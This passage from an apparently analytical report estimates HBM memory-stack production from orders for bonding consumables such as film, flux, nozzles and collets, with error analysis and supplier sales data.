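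The MR-MUF process uses flux, and consumption should rise with the number of chips dipped. If each dip left a layer 10 micrometres thick on a 121-square-millimetre chip (again an assumption), the chips in a million 12-high stacks would pick up only about 15 litres. Flux left in the machine dries out, so a plant probably throws some away at fixed intervals regardless of how many chips it bonds. Makers of ordinary processor packages also use flux, and no HBM maker seems to have named its flux supplier.

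Both routes use moulding compound. On the film route, the plant moulds it around the finished stack (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Novel method for NCF flow simulation in HBM thermal compression bonding process*). SK hynix moulds its HBM4 stacks a whole wafer at a time (Ohara, 2026, *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか？*), so the amount of compound it uses depends on the number of base wafers.

Assuming each base wafer holds 500 stacks, a million stacks occupy 2,000 wafers. A layer 0.72 millimetres deep across a whole wafer has a volume of about 50 millilitres, so 2,000 wafers could hold at most about 100 litres of moulding compound, and silicon takes up most of that space. The plant would need more only if it moulded well above the tops of the stacks and ground away the excess.

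A monitor could easily misread orders for compound, because a wafer with fewer stacks uses more of it. When the plant builds no stack on a faulty base chip, compound fills the empty space.

The compound for MR-MUF is currently easier to trace than most because SK hynix buys its MR-MUF materials from Namics under an exclusive agreement. TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026) says the agreement is close to expiring, after which SK hynix could turn to other makers. Nagase's *Liquid Epoxy Encapsulant Material for Semiconductors*, for example, lists a liquid compound for moulding over chips stacked on a wafer.

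### Tape and temporary adhesive

On either route, each wafer needs one sheet of dicing tape, which holds the cut chips for the bonder, so the 24,000 memory wafers in the first example take at least 24,000 sheets. But nearly every chip plant uses dicing tape, so tape sales are hard to tie to HBM. AEI's *Resonac Ramps up Production of Adhesive Film for IC Packaging* reports that Resonac was adding 60% to its capacity for a product that combines dicing tape with a chip adhesive, mainly for memory. This growth is weak evidence about HBM, because HBM chips need solder joints where that adhesive would go, so their makers more likely use plain tape.

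Temporary-bonding adhesive is more specific to HBM. Memory chips for HBM are so thin that the plant has to glue the wafer to a rigid carrier before grinding down its back. Hsu includes both this step and the later removal of the carrier in the general HBM process. Ordinary memory chips don't have vertical wires or metal bumps on their backs, so they can usually be made without a carrier. But makers of interposers and other stacked chips also use one. 3M describes a support tape for interposer wafers that withstands chip stacking and the soldering oven and then peels off cleanly. Adhesive orders would therefore overstate HBM output unless the monitor could separate HBM makers from the other customers.

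### Changes of process that break the ratio

An estimate based only on non-conductive film (NCF) would miss SK hynix, and therefore most of the memory for some AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix holds around 70% of Nvidia's HBM orders for the Vera Rubin generation and will build all of that memory with mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which doesn't use NCF.

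A manufacturer that uses bonding film could also switch to MR-MUF. Evertiq's *Samsung to use MR-MUF tech* relayed a Reuters report that Samsung had ordered MR-MUF equipment to improve its yields, which Samsung denied. If a plant moved half its production to MR-MUF, its film orders would fall by half even though total output stayed the same, and an analyst could identify the reason only from new orders for flux and liquid compound.

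Fluxless bonding would remove flux from the MR-MUF route by using plasma or formic acid vapour to clean the solder instead. Kulicke and Soffa (2026) offer both methods on bonders for memory. Eitan says that formic acid can leave salt crystals, which a plant has to wash off before moulding, whereas the plasma method that ASMPT sells produces only water vapour. Both methods use ordinary industrial chemicals and gases, so a monitor would learn almost nothing from tracking them.

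TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet DealSite, reports that SK hynix evaluated fluxless bonding for its entire 16-high HBM4 production in late 2025. The results fell short of expectations, and the company kept its existing process. The fluxless version would still have used moulding compound between the chips, so compound orders would still have helped in estimating output after flux orders stopped.

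### When HBM may move to hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding would remove the need for film, flux and solder. When HBM makers adopt it depends largely on the stack height limit, currently 775 micrometres, which matches the thickness of a processor wafer. Tom's Hardware explains that a taller stack would stick out above the processor beside it when the maker fits the cooling plate. Hybrid bonding saves height because it leaves no gap between the chips.

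ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that JEDEC was considering raising the thickness limit to about 900 micrometres, which could delay full-scale use of hybrid bonding by five years. ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은* gives a range of 825 to more than 900 micrometres for 20-high stacks, and mentions an industry view that even 50 extra micrometres might be enough to build them with existing methods. Processor makers have a reason to agree to the increase, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC plans to stack processors too, which will make them thicker than 775 micrometres.

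SK hynix has ruled out hybrid bonding for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, so it could adopt the method in HBM5 at the earliest. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Tom's Hardware, expects full-scale use around 2029 to 2030. Hanmi is targeting the same years for its own hybrid bonder. Hanmi benefits from a late change because it makes its money from TC bonders, but SK hynix's plans also suggest a late change. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process control may delay hybrid bonding even for HBM5. Hanmi is still developing TC bonders, and its model for larger HBM chips, once due by the end of 2026, is now due in 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*.

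Samsung may adopt hybrid bonding sooner. Seo writes in *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'* that the company has given customers hybrid-bonded samples based on HBM4, wants to sell some hybrid-bonded HBM4E, and is testing through 2027 whether the method suits mass production. In *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*, Wang (2026) cites a report in The Elec that Samsung is preparing a line of about 50 hybrid bonders at Pyeongtaek for both HBM and logic chips.

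Fifty machines would be more than a pilot line. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives a rate of about 1,600 chips an hour for a hybrid bonding system from Applied Materials and Besi. At that rate, 50 bonders running nonstop could place enough chips for 3.6 million 16-high stacks in a 720-hour month. Actual HBM output would be much lower, because the line will also make logic chips and Samsung may buy slower machines. None of these stacks would need film, so a monitor who relied on film alone would miss all of the line's HBM output.

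A partial switch to hybrid bonding would be harder to notice. If Samsung used it for 4 of the 16 layers in each stack, film use per stack would fall by a quarter, and an estimate based on the old ratio would be 25% too low. On present evidence, film should remain a usable measure of most production that now uses it until about 2029. Samsung's HBM4E is the most likely early exception.

### What a hybrid line still needs

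A hybrid line replaces film and flux with very careful polishing and cleaning. Tom's Hardware reports that the insulating surface can vary in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, and that a single particle smaller than a micrometre can leave a gap across many copper pads. The plant therefore buys polishing slurry, polishing pads and cleaning chemicals for each wafer. An and Zhao note that polishing for packaging takes longer and removes thicker layers than polishing earlier in chipmaking, so each wafer should need more of these supplies. But all advanced chip plants buy slurry and pads, so a monitor would struggle to tell which purchases were for HBM.

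The last column of the table below is partly inferred from the steps that a hybrid-bonded stack still has to go through.

| Material | Current route | Use depends on | Suppliers | Needed on a hybrid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Film | Memory wafers | Resonac, Henkel, Namics, WaferChem, LG Chem | No |
| Release film | Film, on some bonders | Bonds | None named for HBM | Probably not |
| Flux | MR-MUF | Chips dipped | None named for HBM | No |
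| Moulding compound | Both | Base wafers and empty sites | Namics for SK hynix; Nagase sells a similar type | Probably, around the stack |
| Dicing tape | Both | All wafers | Resonac sells a combined tape and adhesive | Yes |
| Temporary-bonding adhesive | Both | Thinned wafers | None named for HBM; 3M sells a related tape | Probably |
| Polishing slurry and pads | Both | Wafers and polishing steps | Resonac sells slurry | Yes, probably more |

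A hybrid line would also still use collets. It might replace them sooner than a TC line does, because a dirty collet could leave particles on a surface that must be almost perfectly clean. Collets and temporary-bonding adhesive are the best candidates for a measure that would still work after a switch between any of the three processes, although other makers of stacked chips also buy both.

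## Calculating stack output from part orders

Sales records tell a monitor how many parts a plant bought, which may differ from how many it wore out. The plant may have put some parts in storage, broken some, or fitted some to machines that make other products. Over any period the numbers have to balance:

O = W + ΔI + X

where O is the number of parts delivered to the plant, W the number that wear out making HBM, ΔI the change in the plant's inventory, and X the number it scraps unused or uses up on other products. ΔI is negative when the plant runs down its spares.

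Suppose a plant receives 700 nozzles in a year. It adds 60 to its stores, uses up 40 on processor packages, and wears out the other 600 on HBM. A monitor who assumed that all 700 wore out on HBM would overestimate output by 17%.

A new production line also needs a nozzle on every bond head before it makes anything. A line of 20 two-head bonders needs 40 nozzles. These belong in ΔI because none has worn out yet.

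### From worn parts to good stacks

Once the monitor has an estimate of W, output follows from

N ≈ (W × L ÷ n) × s

where N is the number of good stacks, L the average part life, n the number of bonds per stack (or picks, for collets) and s the share of stacks that pass their tests. W × L is the total number of bonds the worn-out parts completed. Dividing by n gives the number of stacks the plant built, and multiplying by s removes the failures.

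L has to be the average life at the plant in question, including working parts that technicians replaced. If a nozzle could last 150,000 bonds but the plant changes it after 100,000, L is 100,000.

As in the film estimate, one bad bond can ruin a stack, so s = pⁿ, where p is the share of good bonds. If 99.8% of bonds are good, 97.6% of 12-high stacks and 96.8% of 16-high stacks pass. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, use the same kind of formula. At 99% per bond, it gives about 89% for a 12-high stack, slightly more than the 87% they report. They warn that real yields fall faster than the formula predicts as stacks get taller, because small defects add up. A slight tilt may be harmless over a few layers but ruin a stack with many. A monitor should therefore use a measured value of s if it can get one.

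If each of the 600 worn-out nozzles lasted for 100,000 bonds, together they completed 60 million bonds, enough for 5 million 12-high stacks. At a yield of 99.8% per bond, about 4.9 million of those stacks would pass.

The assumed nozzle life affects the estimate far more than the yield does. Pristauz's two lifetimes for tool holders, 30,000 and 2 million cycles, show how much the life of a bond-head part can vary. The same 600 nozzles would imply 1.5 million stacks before yield loss if each lasted 30,000 bonds, and 100 million if each lasted 2 million. Nozzle life probably doesn't vary that much, but no published nozzle life rules out either figure.

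The number of stacks also depends on their height. Sixty million bonds could make 7.5 million 8-high stacks or 3.75 million 16-high ones. Total memory is nearly the same in both cases because it depends on the number of chips. Eitan gives the capacity of an HBM4 memory chip as 24 or 32 gigabits (3 or 4 gigabytes), so sixty million chips hold 180 or 240 million gigabytes before yield loss. A limit written in gigabytes would therefore be easier to check from part orders than a limit on the number of stacks.

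### Random error and calibration error

Some nozzles last longer than others. The coefficient of variation, c, measures this spread as the standard deviation of nozzle life divided by the mean. If nozzles last 100,000 bonds on average and c is 0.5, the standard deviation is 50,000 bonds.

Over many nozzles, the early and late failures mostly cancel out. Renewal theory, the mathematics of replacing parts each time they fail, shows how quickly. In a long run of T bonds, one head needs T ÷ L nozzles on average, and the standard deviation of that number is about c × √(T ÷ L). Dividing the second figure by the first gives a relative error of about

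c ÷ √k

where k is the number of replacements. The same result holds for many heads together, as long as each goes through many nozzles. With c at 0.5, 400 replacements give a random error of 2.5%. For the 600 nozzles in the example, it is about 2%, or 100,000 stacks in 5 million.

Nobody seems to have published c for bonder parts, but its value hardly affects the conclusion. If a plant changes every nozzle after a fixed number of bonds, c is close to zero. If most nozzles fail through accidents that are equally likely at any age, c is close to 1, and the error for 400 replacements is only 5%.

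The formula assumes that nozzles fail independently. A faulty batch or a contaminated roll of film could shorten the lives of many nozzles at once. If the 400 nozzles came in 8 batches of 50, and all the nozzles in a batch lasted equally long, the monitor would have only 8 independent lifetimes to average, and the error would be 18%.

Calibration error is an error in L, and counting more orders does not reduce it. If the monitor believes that nozzles last for 100,000 bonds when they last for 130,000, true output is 30% higher than the estimate, whether the monitor has counted 400 replacements or 40,000. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a random error of 2.5% and a calibration error of 30% give a total of 30.1%. Even a perfect record of every nozzle sold would reduce the total only to 30%, so the monitor would gain much more by measuring part life.

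### Measuring part life at an inspected plant

Inspectors could measure L by following nozzles from installation to replacement. The random error of the average is again c ÷ √k. If c is 0.5, following 25 nozzles gives L to within about 10%, and following 100 gives it to within 5%.

The measurement need not take long. At 500 bonds an hour per head, the rate of Besi's older Datacon machine, a nozzle with a life of 100,000 bonds lasts 200 hours. Forty heads running nonstop would use 100 nozzles in about three weeks. If each nozzle lasted a million bonds, it would take nearly seven months.

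Inspectors might be able to use machine logs instead of watching the machines for all of that time. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of slides from Kulicke and Soffa, describes how engineers use these logs to find out why a bonder runs slower than their model predicts. Besi lists "bond traces" and a viewer for them among the software features of its newer TC bonder. If such logs also record nozzle changes, an inspector could count the bonds between changes over previous months.

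Old logs would also help detect whether a plant changed how often it replaced parts during an inspection. Suppose it normally replaces nozzles after 100,000 bonds but does so after 70,000 while inspectors are present. The monitor would then use an L of 70,000 and underestimate the plant's later output by 30%. Logs from before the inspection would show the longer lives, unless the plant had altered them.

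An L measured at one plant may not apply to another, which could use a different nozzle, run a hotter cycle or tolerate more wear. If such differences introduce an error of 15% (an assumed figure), on top of a measurement error of 5% and a random error of 2%, the combined error is about 16%. The estimate in the example would then be 5 million stacks, give or take 0.8 million. That would cast serious doubt on a declaration of 2 million stacks, but not on one of 4.5 million.

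### A ceiling from the number of bonders

A monitor that can't measure part life can still use the machine count to limit the estimate from above:

ceiling = M × r × h × A ÷ n

The ceiling is given by the earlier throughput formula with uptime, A, in place of utilization. Uptime is the largest share of hours that a bonder could realistically run, with the rest spent on repairs, cleaning and part changes. The ceiling leaves out yield, so it counts all stacks built, including defective ones.

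None of the three large HBM makers appears to publish the hourly rate, r, for its own lines, so the table uses general figures for TC bonders. It assumes a state has 20 bonders building 12-high stacks for a year at 90% uptime.

| Chips per hour | Basis | Ceiling, million stacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Low end of Patel's 2022 range | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | High end of Patel's range; Besi's older machine | 13.1 |
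| 1,236 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, film at 80 °C | 16.2 |
| 1,726 | *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, film at 150 °C | 22.7 |
| 2,500 | Besi, newer machine, one-second bond | 32.9 |

The two Kulicke and Soffa rates are for bonding with film on a machine with two heads. The temperature is the nozzle's when it picks up the chip. In the company's breakdown of a film cycle, heating takes 40% of the time and cooling 31%. Picking up the chip at 150 °C instead of 80 °C shortens both steps and raises the rate by 40%. A plant that made this change would raise its output ceiling by the same proportion without buying more bonders.

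Besi sells its newer machine for processor packages and says the rate of 2,500 depends on the product and process. A film line would probably run more slowly. The machine heats at over 400 °C per second and, according to Besi, cools at over 75 °C per second. At those minimum rates, heating by 200 °C takes about 0.5 seconds and cooling by the same amount takes 2.7 seconds. Adding one second for the bond gives a cycle of 4.2 seconds, or roughly 1,700 chips an hour with two heads working.

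Some advertised speeds leave out the time spent bonding. In 2015, Kulicke and Soffa gave a "sprint" speed of 3,000 chips an hour for a two-head machine, more than twice its rate with film at 80 °C. *Toray FlipChip Bonder*, an equipment page from the Canadian electronics research centre C2MI, lists the machine's cycle as 2 seconds per chip. This would be 1,800 chips an hour, but the figure probably covers only the machine's movements, because 2 seconds is very short for heating and cooling.

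The same caution applies to hybrid bonders. Tom's Hardware reports that Besi rates its Chameo machines at nearly 2,000 chips an hour, but Besi labels this a dry-cycle figure, meaning that the machine goes through its movements without bonding.

To calculate a ceiling on output, the monitor should use the highest rate the process allows. If it used 1,000 and the plant ran at 1,700, it would wrongly rule out some of the plant's possible output. On SK hynix's original oven route, the fastest machine might not be a TC bonder. Patel's 2022 article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives a rate of 3,000 to 10,000 chips an hour for ordinary flip-chip machines, which place chips without soldering them. They cost about $450,000 each, compared with $1.25 million for an advanced TC bonder. They are faster but less accurate, possibly too inaccurate for HBM, but a monitor that ignored them could set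 the ceiling too low.

The number of bonders, M, also needs care. ASMPT advertises more than 500 TC bonders in mass production worldwide, but that total includes machines used for processors as well as memory. Some machines bought for HBM turn out to be unsuitable. Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in 2024 did not work for its 12-high HBM3E. M can also grow quickly. If a state with 20 bonders added around 50 more, the number Micron reportedly ordered from Hanmi, its output ceiling would rise by a factor of about 3.5. According to TrendForce, Hanmi planned to expand its newest factory's annual capacity from 264 TC bonders to 420 within a year.

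Uptime depends partly on service from the machine's maker. In April 2025, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants in a dispute over SK hynix's orders from a rival, Hanwha. Patel and colleagues thought that within months, if not weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without this service. A state cut off from foreign service engineers might therefore produce far less than the ceiling, at least until it trained its own.

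Even a generous limit on bonding speed rules out the highest estimates. At 2,500 chips an hour, the 20 bonders could complete about 394 million bonds in a year. If they wore out 600 nozzles, the average nozzle life can't have been more than about 657,000 bonds, which rules out a life of 2 million. This lowers the highest possible output from 100 million stacks to 33 million, or to 23 million at the more likely film rate of 1,726 chips an hour.

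### Combining several parts with film

The monitor can make separate estimates from nozzles, collets and heaters and average them. If each estimate has an error of 30% and the errors are independent, the average of the three has an error of about 17% (30% ÷ √3).

They are unlikely to be fully independent. A wrong value for yield or stack height shifts all three estimates in the same direction, and so does a mistake about how many of the plant's bonders make HBM. For m estimates with the same error e, the error of the average is

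e × √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. With three parts and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls from 30% only to about 24%.

One well-measured part gives a better estimate of output than several poorly measured ones. Suppose the monitor knows collet life to within 10% and nozzle life to within 30%, with independent errors. The best weighted average of the two resulting estimates has an error of 9.5%, hardly better than using collets alone.

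Orders for the poorly measured part can still help detect a change at the plant. If nozzle orders halve while collet orders stay the same, the plant has probably bought longer-lasting nozzles or started using each one for longer. If both halve together, a fall in output is more likely.

Film gives a more independent check because the length a plant needs depends on wafers and chip yields, not on part life. Suppose the plant with the 600 nozzles also used 50 kilometres of non-conductive film. At 0.3 metres per wafer, that covers about 167,000 wafers. With the earlier range of 260 to 500 usable chips per wafer, the plant had 43 to 83 million chips to bond, enough for 3.6 to 6.9 million 12-high stacks before subtracting failures.

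The monitor can also use this result to estimate nozzle life. Dividing the number of chips by the 600 nozzles gives an average of 72,000 to 139,000 bonds, a much narrower range than 30,000 to 2 million. If the plant later switched to the MR-MUF route and stopped buying film, the monitor could start from this estimate, although the new route would probably change nozzle life.

### Detecting a change at one plant

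If a plant keeps using the same parts in the same way, L, n and s are the same in both years and drop out when the monitor compares them:

N₂ ÷ N₁ = W₂ ÷ W₁

where the numbers mark the earlier and later year. If a plant wore out 600 nozzles last year and 720 this year, its output rose by about 20%, whether a nozzle lasts for 30,000 bonds or 2 million. A calibration error that makes the monitor's estimate for one year 30% too low makes the other year's 30% too low as well.

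Only the random errors remain, and they are small. The error in a ratio is about c × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of replacements in the two years. With c at 0.5 and 600 and 720 replacements, the error is 2.8%. A rise of 20% is about seven times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With around 600 replacements a year, the monitor could expect to detect changes as small as about 6%.

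This makes part orders more useful at a plant where inspectors have already confirmed one year's output. If they counted 4 million good stacks in the first year and the plant wore out 20% more nozzles in the second, its output in the second year should be about 4.8 million. A secret plant has no confirmed year, so the monitor would have to rely on a part life measured elsewhere.

The comparison also fails if L changes between the two years, for example because a new film dirties nozzles sooner. Collet orders would again help reveal such a change.

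### When orders lag behind use or exaggerate it

These comparisons require the number of parts worn out, but the monitor sees only the number ordered. Over a few months, the two numbers can differ widely even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Suppose a plant wears out 50 nozzles a month and keeps three months' supply (150) in stock. Output then rises by 20%. The plant now needs 60 nozzles a month and wants 180 in stock, so in the first month it orders 90, of which 60 replace worn nozzles and 30 add to the stock. Orders have risen by 80% in response to a 20% rise in output, and the next month they fall back to 60. If output had fallen by 20% instead, the plant would have ordered only 10 nozzles that month, and a monitor might have concluded that the plant had almost shut down.

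The swings get larger further up the supply chain. If the plant buys through a distributor who also keeps three months' supply, the distributor sees orders jump from 50 to 90 and decides to hold 270 nozzles instead of 150. It orders 210 from the manufacturer, more than four times the usual number. In 1997 the operations researchers Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced this pattern, the bullwhip effect, to four causes: buyers adjusting their forecasts after each change in demand, buyers saving up their orders into large batches, price discounts, and shortages in which buyers ask for more than they need. Deliveries to the plant are therefore better evidence for a monitor than a manufacturer's shipments to its distributors.

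Some of these conditions already exist in the market for bonders. In April 2025, TrendForce cited Korean press reports that Hanmi held 90% of the market for TC bonders used on HBM3E and that memory makers were scrambling to secure orders. A plant that feared a shortage of spares might well order a year's supply at once. Companies may also place orders for reasons unrelated to production. After Hanmi withdrew its engineers, SK hynix placed a small order for its machines, which Patel and colleagues think was meant mainly to placate Hanmi. A plant could buy spare parts for the same reason.

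Long-lived parts pose a different problem because plants rarely order them. At Watlow's test life of 460,000 cycles, 60 million bonds would wear out about 130 heaters a year. A plant might buy them in two lots of 65 and order none in the other ten months. Inventory managers call this intermittent demand. J. D. Croston showed in 1972 that the usual running average is too high just after such an order arrives. He proposed estimating the typical order size and the typical gap between orders separately, then dividing the size by the gap. For the heaters, that is 65 divided by 6 months, or about 11 a month, and this estimate doesn't jump each time a lot arrives.

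Plants also order parts before they use them. A nozzle ordered in January might arrive in March and stay in storage until June, so comparing January's orders with January's output would be misleading, especially while a new line is starting up and buying parts for stacks it has yet to make. The monitor could measure the typical delay at an inspected plant and shift the order figures by that amount.

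Averaging over a longer period reduces the error from ordinary changes in inventory, but not the error from deliberate stockpiling by a state. If the plant's stock can rise or fall by 150 nozzles and it wears out 600 a year, an estimate based on one year of deliveries could be wrong by up to 25%. Over three years, 150 nozzles are only about 8% of the 1,800 that wear out. But a state that was under-declaring would then have three years to build up undeclared memory, and the plant might have switched to a longer-lasting nozzle in the meantime. One year is probably a reasonable compromise for nozzles and collets, as long as inspectors can count the spares in the plant's stores at the start and end of the year.

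## What parts suppliers can see in their sales

All these calculations assume that purchases of parts rise and fall with production. No supplier seems to publish how many nozzles or collets it sells to HBM makers, so outsiders can't test this directly. But a Singapore toolmaker and the bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa both report sales of parts that chip plants wear out. Their figures support the general claim, though almost none of those sales are for HBM production.

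### Tool sales at Micro-Mechanics

The Singapore firm Micro-Mechanics sells consumable tools for assembling and testing chips, including rubber pick-up tips and ejector needles. It also makes parts for makers of wafer-processing machines. Its *Annual Report Financial Year 2024* (2024) covers the year to June 2024, when chipmakers and equipment makers cut production and worked through excess stock. Sales at the Asian units, which concentrate on the consumable tools, fell 1.7% to S$47.7 million. Sales at the US unit, which serves the equipment makers, fell 45%, from S$18.5 million to S$10.2 million.

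This is roughly what one would expect if tool sales follow machine use and equipment part sales follow investment. A plant can put off buying a new machine for a year, but it still wears out tips on the machines it has.

However, the difference may make tool sales look steadier than they are. The whole group's sales had already fallen by 19% the year before, from S$82.5 million to S$67.0 million. If the US unit alone had caused that drop, it would have had to sell S$34 million in fiscal 2022, nearly twice as much as in fiscal 2023. Tool sales therefore probably fell in fiscal 2023 too, and the 1.7% change came when they were already low. During fiscal 2024 the company also changed what its US unit makes, so some of that unit's fall and later recovery had little to do with the market.

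Tool sales have since grown, by 5.7% in fiscal 2025 (The Edge Singapore) and 19.8% in fiscal 2026 (Micro-Mechanics, 2026). The first two rows of the table use sales by region, and the last two use sales by business segment. The two series are consistent, because a 5.7% rise to S$50.4 million in fiscal 2025 implies sales of S$47.7 million in fiscal 2024, which matches the regional figure.

| Year to June | Consumable tools, S$ million | Change | Wafer-equipment parts, S$ million | Change |
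|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48.5 (by subtraction) | | 18.5 | |
| 2024 | 47.7 | −1.7% | 10.2 | −45% |
| 2025 | 50.4 | +5.7% | 14.8 | +45.5% |
| 2026 | 60.4 | +19.8% | 15.1 | +2.3% |

Growth in tool sales sped up during fiscal 2026. Sales were 7.9% higher than a year earlier in July to September 2025 and, by subtraction, about 17% higher in October to December. The rise was 20.9% in January to March (Teo, 2026, *Micro-Mechanics reports 18.8% y-o-y increase in net profit for 3QFY2026*) and 33.1% in the last quarter.

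These sales are measured in Singapore dollars, so they can grow even if the company sells no more tools. Micro-Mechanics' *First Quarter Results Financial Statement And Related Announcement* (2025) attributes the 7.9% rise mainly to a "favourable product mix", which presumably means that customers bought more of the expensive tools. Exchange rates could also have raised sales by as much as 0.7%, because the yuan gained 1.9% against the Singapore dollar that quarter and China provided 36.2% of the group's sales.

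Sales can also fall while orders rise. In the same quarter, the company's sales of wafer-equipment parts were 15.3% lower than a year earlier because of delays and shortages of material, while new orders for those parts were 20.1% higher than in the previous quarter. A monitor who saw only the sales would have thought demand was falling.

### Why chip units matter more than chip revenue

A collet wears about the same amount whether the chip it lifts sells for one dollar or a hundred. Tool sales should therefore follow the number of chips that plants assemble. Chip revenue is a poor substitute for that number, especially when prices are rising.

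Micro-Mechanics' tool sales have diverged from world chip revenue. In the year to June 2024, its tool sales fell slightly while chip revenue grew by 9.8%, according to figures it quotes from the statistics body WSTS. In July and August 2025, chip revenue was 20.6% and 21.7% higher than a year earlier, but tool sales for the quarter were only 7.9% higher. Micro-Mechanics warns investors that its sales may not follow those of the chip industry.

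Neither gap refutes the idea that tools follow production. Memory prices recovered in early 2024 and AI processors are very expensive, so revenue could rise much faster than the number of chips. An analyst on Kulicke & Soffa's *KLIC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) said that PC and phone makers expected to ship fewer units in 2026, even though the chip-assembly business was recovering strongly. But tool sales could also have lagged because chipmakers were using tools they already had in stock. Micro-Mechanics compares itself only with chip revenue.

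HBM makes up too small a share of the world's chips for a total chip count to show much about its output. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, counted 1.15 trillion semiconductor units shipped in 2021. Five million 12-high HBM stacks contain 60 million memory chips, or about one in every 19,000 of those units. To test whether tool sales follow production, an analyst needs to know how busy the assembly machines were, and Kulicke & Soffa publishes estimates of that.

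### Aftermarket sales at Kulicke & Soffa

Most of Kulicke & Soffa's machines are ball bonders, which connect a chip to its package with fine wires. The company regularly tells investors how busy its customers' machines are. In *Segment Information*, it reports its aftermarket business, which sells parts and services for machines already in use, as one of four segments.

Kulicke & Soffa's aftermarket sales in October to December 2025 were 14% higher than a year earlier, which the company attributed to more production and higher utilization at customers' plants. It estimated that ball bonders for memory were running at more than 85% of capacity, up from about 75% the previous year. If the number of machines stayed the same, a rise from 75% to 85% would mean about 13% more work.

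The three growth rates for that quarter were similar, at about 13% for work done on memory ball bonders, 14% for Kulicke & Soffa's aftermarket and about 17% for Micro-Mechanics' tools. Sales of new equipment grew much faster. Kulicke & Soffa's revenue from general semiconductor customers, its largest group, was over 90% higher than a year earlier.

This is probably the best public evidence that parts sales follow production, but it is fairly weak. The 13% covers only memory, while the two sales figures cover many kinds of chip, so some of the agreement may be luck. Kulicke & Soffa doesn't explain how it measures utilization, and it has an interest in describing its customers as busy.

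The figures agree less well later. In Kulicke & Soffa's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the company put utilization at around 90% for both memory and general chips, and above 95% in China. A rise in utilization from 75% to 90% would mean 20% more work on the same machines, but Micro-Mechanics' tool sales in April to June 2026 were 33.1% higher than a year earlier. New machines could account for the difference, since Kulicke & Soffa's total revenue had more than doubled. Plants may also have bought extra spares or more expensive tools. A monitor who attributed the whole 33.1% to higher production could easily have overestimated how much production rose.

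Kulicke & Soffa's aftermarket sales also show that parts sales can grow strongly with almost no contribution from HBM. In February 2026 the company had about 120 TC bonders in the field, mainly for processors and other logic chips. It had shipped its first HBM machine only in the previous quarter, to a memory maker's US site, where the customer was still testing it. The company expected volume production in fiscal 2027. Its existing memory business is mostly NAND, the chips that store data in phones and solid-state drives.

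The segment includes much more than wear parts and consumables. edgar.tools' *Kulicke & Soffa Industries Inc* lists maintenance, repair and upgrades among the company's aftermarket services. According to Kulicke & Soffa (2025), the segment has also included parts and services for machines that assemble electronic products, a business the company decided in March 2025 to close. As those customers leave, aftermarket sales could fall even if every bonder stays busy.

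The August call gives no dollar figure for the aftermarket, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The company forecast revenue of $375 million for the next quarter, 13.5% more than in April to June, so it earned about $330 million in that earlier quarter. General semiconductor, memory, and automotive and industrial customers accounted for about $285 million of this, and most of the remaining $45 million or so was probably aftermarket.

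### Parts revenue at Besi, ASMPT and Hanmi

Kulicke & Soffa's competitors have sold more machines to HBM makers, so their parts sales should contain more information about HBM. But Besi, ASMPT and Hanmi don't appear to publish parts revenue separately for TC bonders, let alone for those on HBM lines.

Besi makes machines that attach, mould and plate many kinds of chip, and reports them as a single segment. ASMPT has long divided its sales between chip-packaging machines and machines that mount components on circuit boards, so it would report TC bonder parts together with parts for wire bonders and other packaging equipment.

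Hanmi's figures would be the most useful, because it reportedly dominated the market for HBM3E bonders. Its spare-parts sales should depend on HBM far more than Kulicke & Soffa's do. But Hanmi also sells machines that saw and sort finished chip packages, so even its total parts revenue would need to be split by machine type.

| Sales series | What it combines | Why it can't isolate HBM |
|---|---|---|
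| Micro-Mechanics, consumable tools | Tools for packaging, assembly and testing | The group has more than 600 customers, and sales are in dollars |
| Kulicke & Soffa, aftermarket | Parts, repairs, upgrades and other services | The company had shipped only one HBM bonder by the end of 2025 |
| Besi, company accounts | Machines and parts for attaching, moulding and plating chips | TC bonder parts have no separate line |
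| ASMPT, chip-packaging segment | TC bonders, wire bonders and other equipment | The total covers logic, memory and other chips |
| Hanmi, company accounts | TC bonders, sawing and sorting machines, and parts | Parts for HBM bonders have no separate line |

Even a large change in HBM output would barely affect such totals. In the earlier example, a plant wore out 600 nozzles to build 5 million 12-high stacks. At 100,000 picks each, it would also need about 600 collets. If a nozzle costs S$1,000 and a collet S$50 (both assumed), the plant spends S$630,000 a year on them, or about 1% of Micro-Mechanics' tool sales in fiscal 2026. If Micro-Mechanics supplied all these parts and the plant doubled its output, the company's tool sales would rise by about 1%, compared with their actual growth of nearly 20% that year.

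The breakdown of sales by country doesn't help either. Micro-Mechanics discusses sales in China, Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines and Taiwan for July to September 2025. Those sales add up to about S$12.4 million of the group's S$16.7 million. The other S$4.3 million covers the United States and everywhere else, including South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix have their main plants.

### What a drawing can identify

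The supplier knows much more than it publishes. For each order, it has a quantity, a delivery address and usually a part number or drawing. If the drawing shows what kind of chip the part handles, the supplier could count HBM parts separately.

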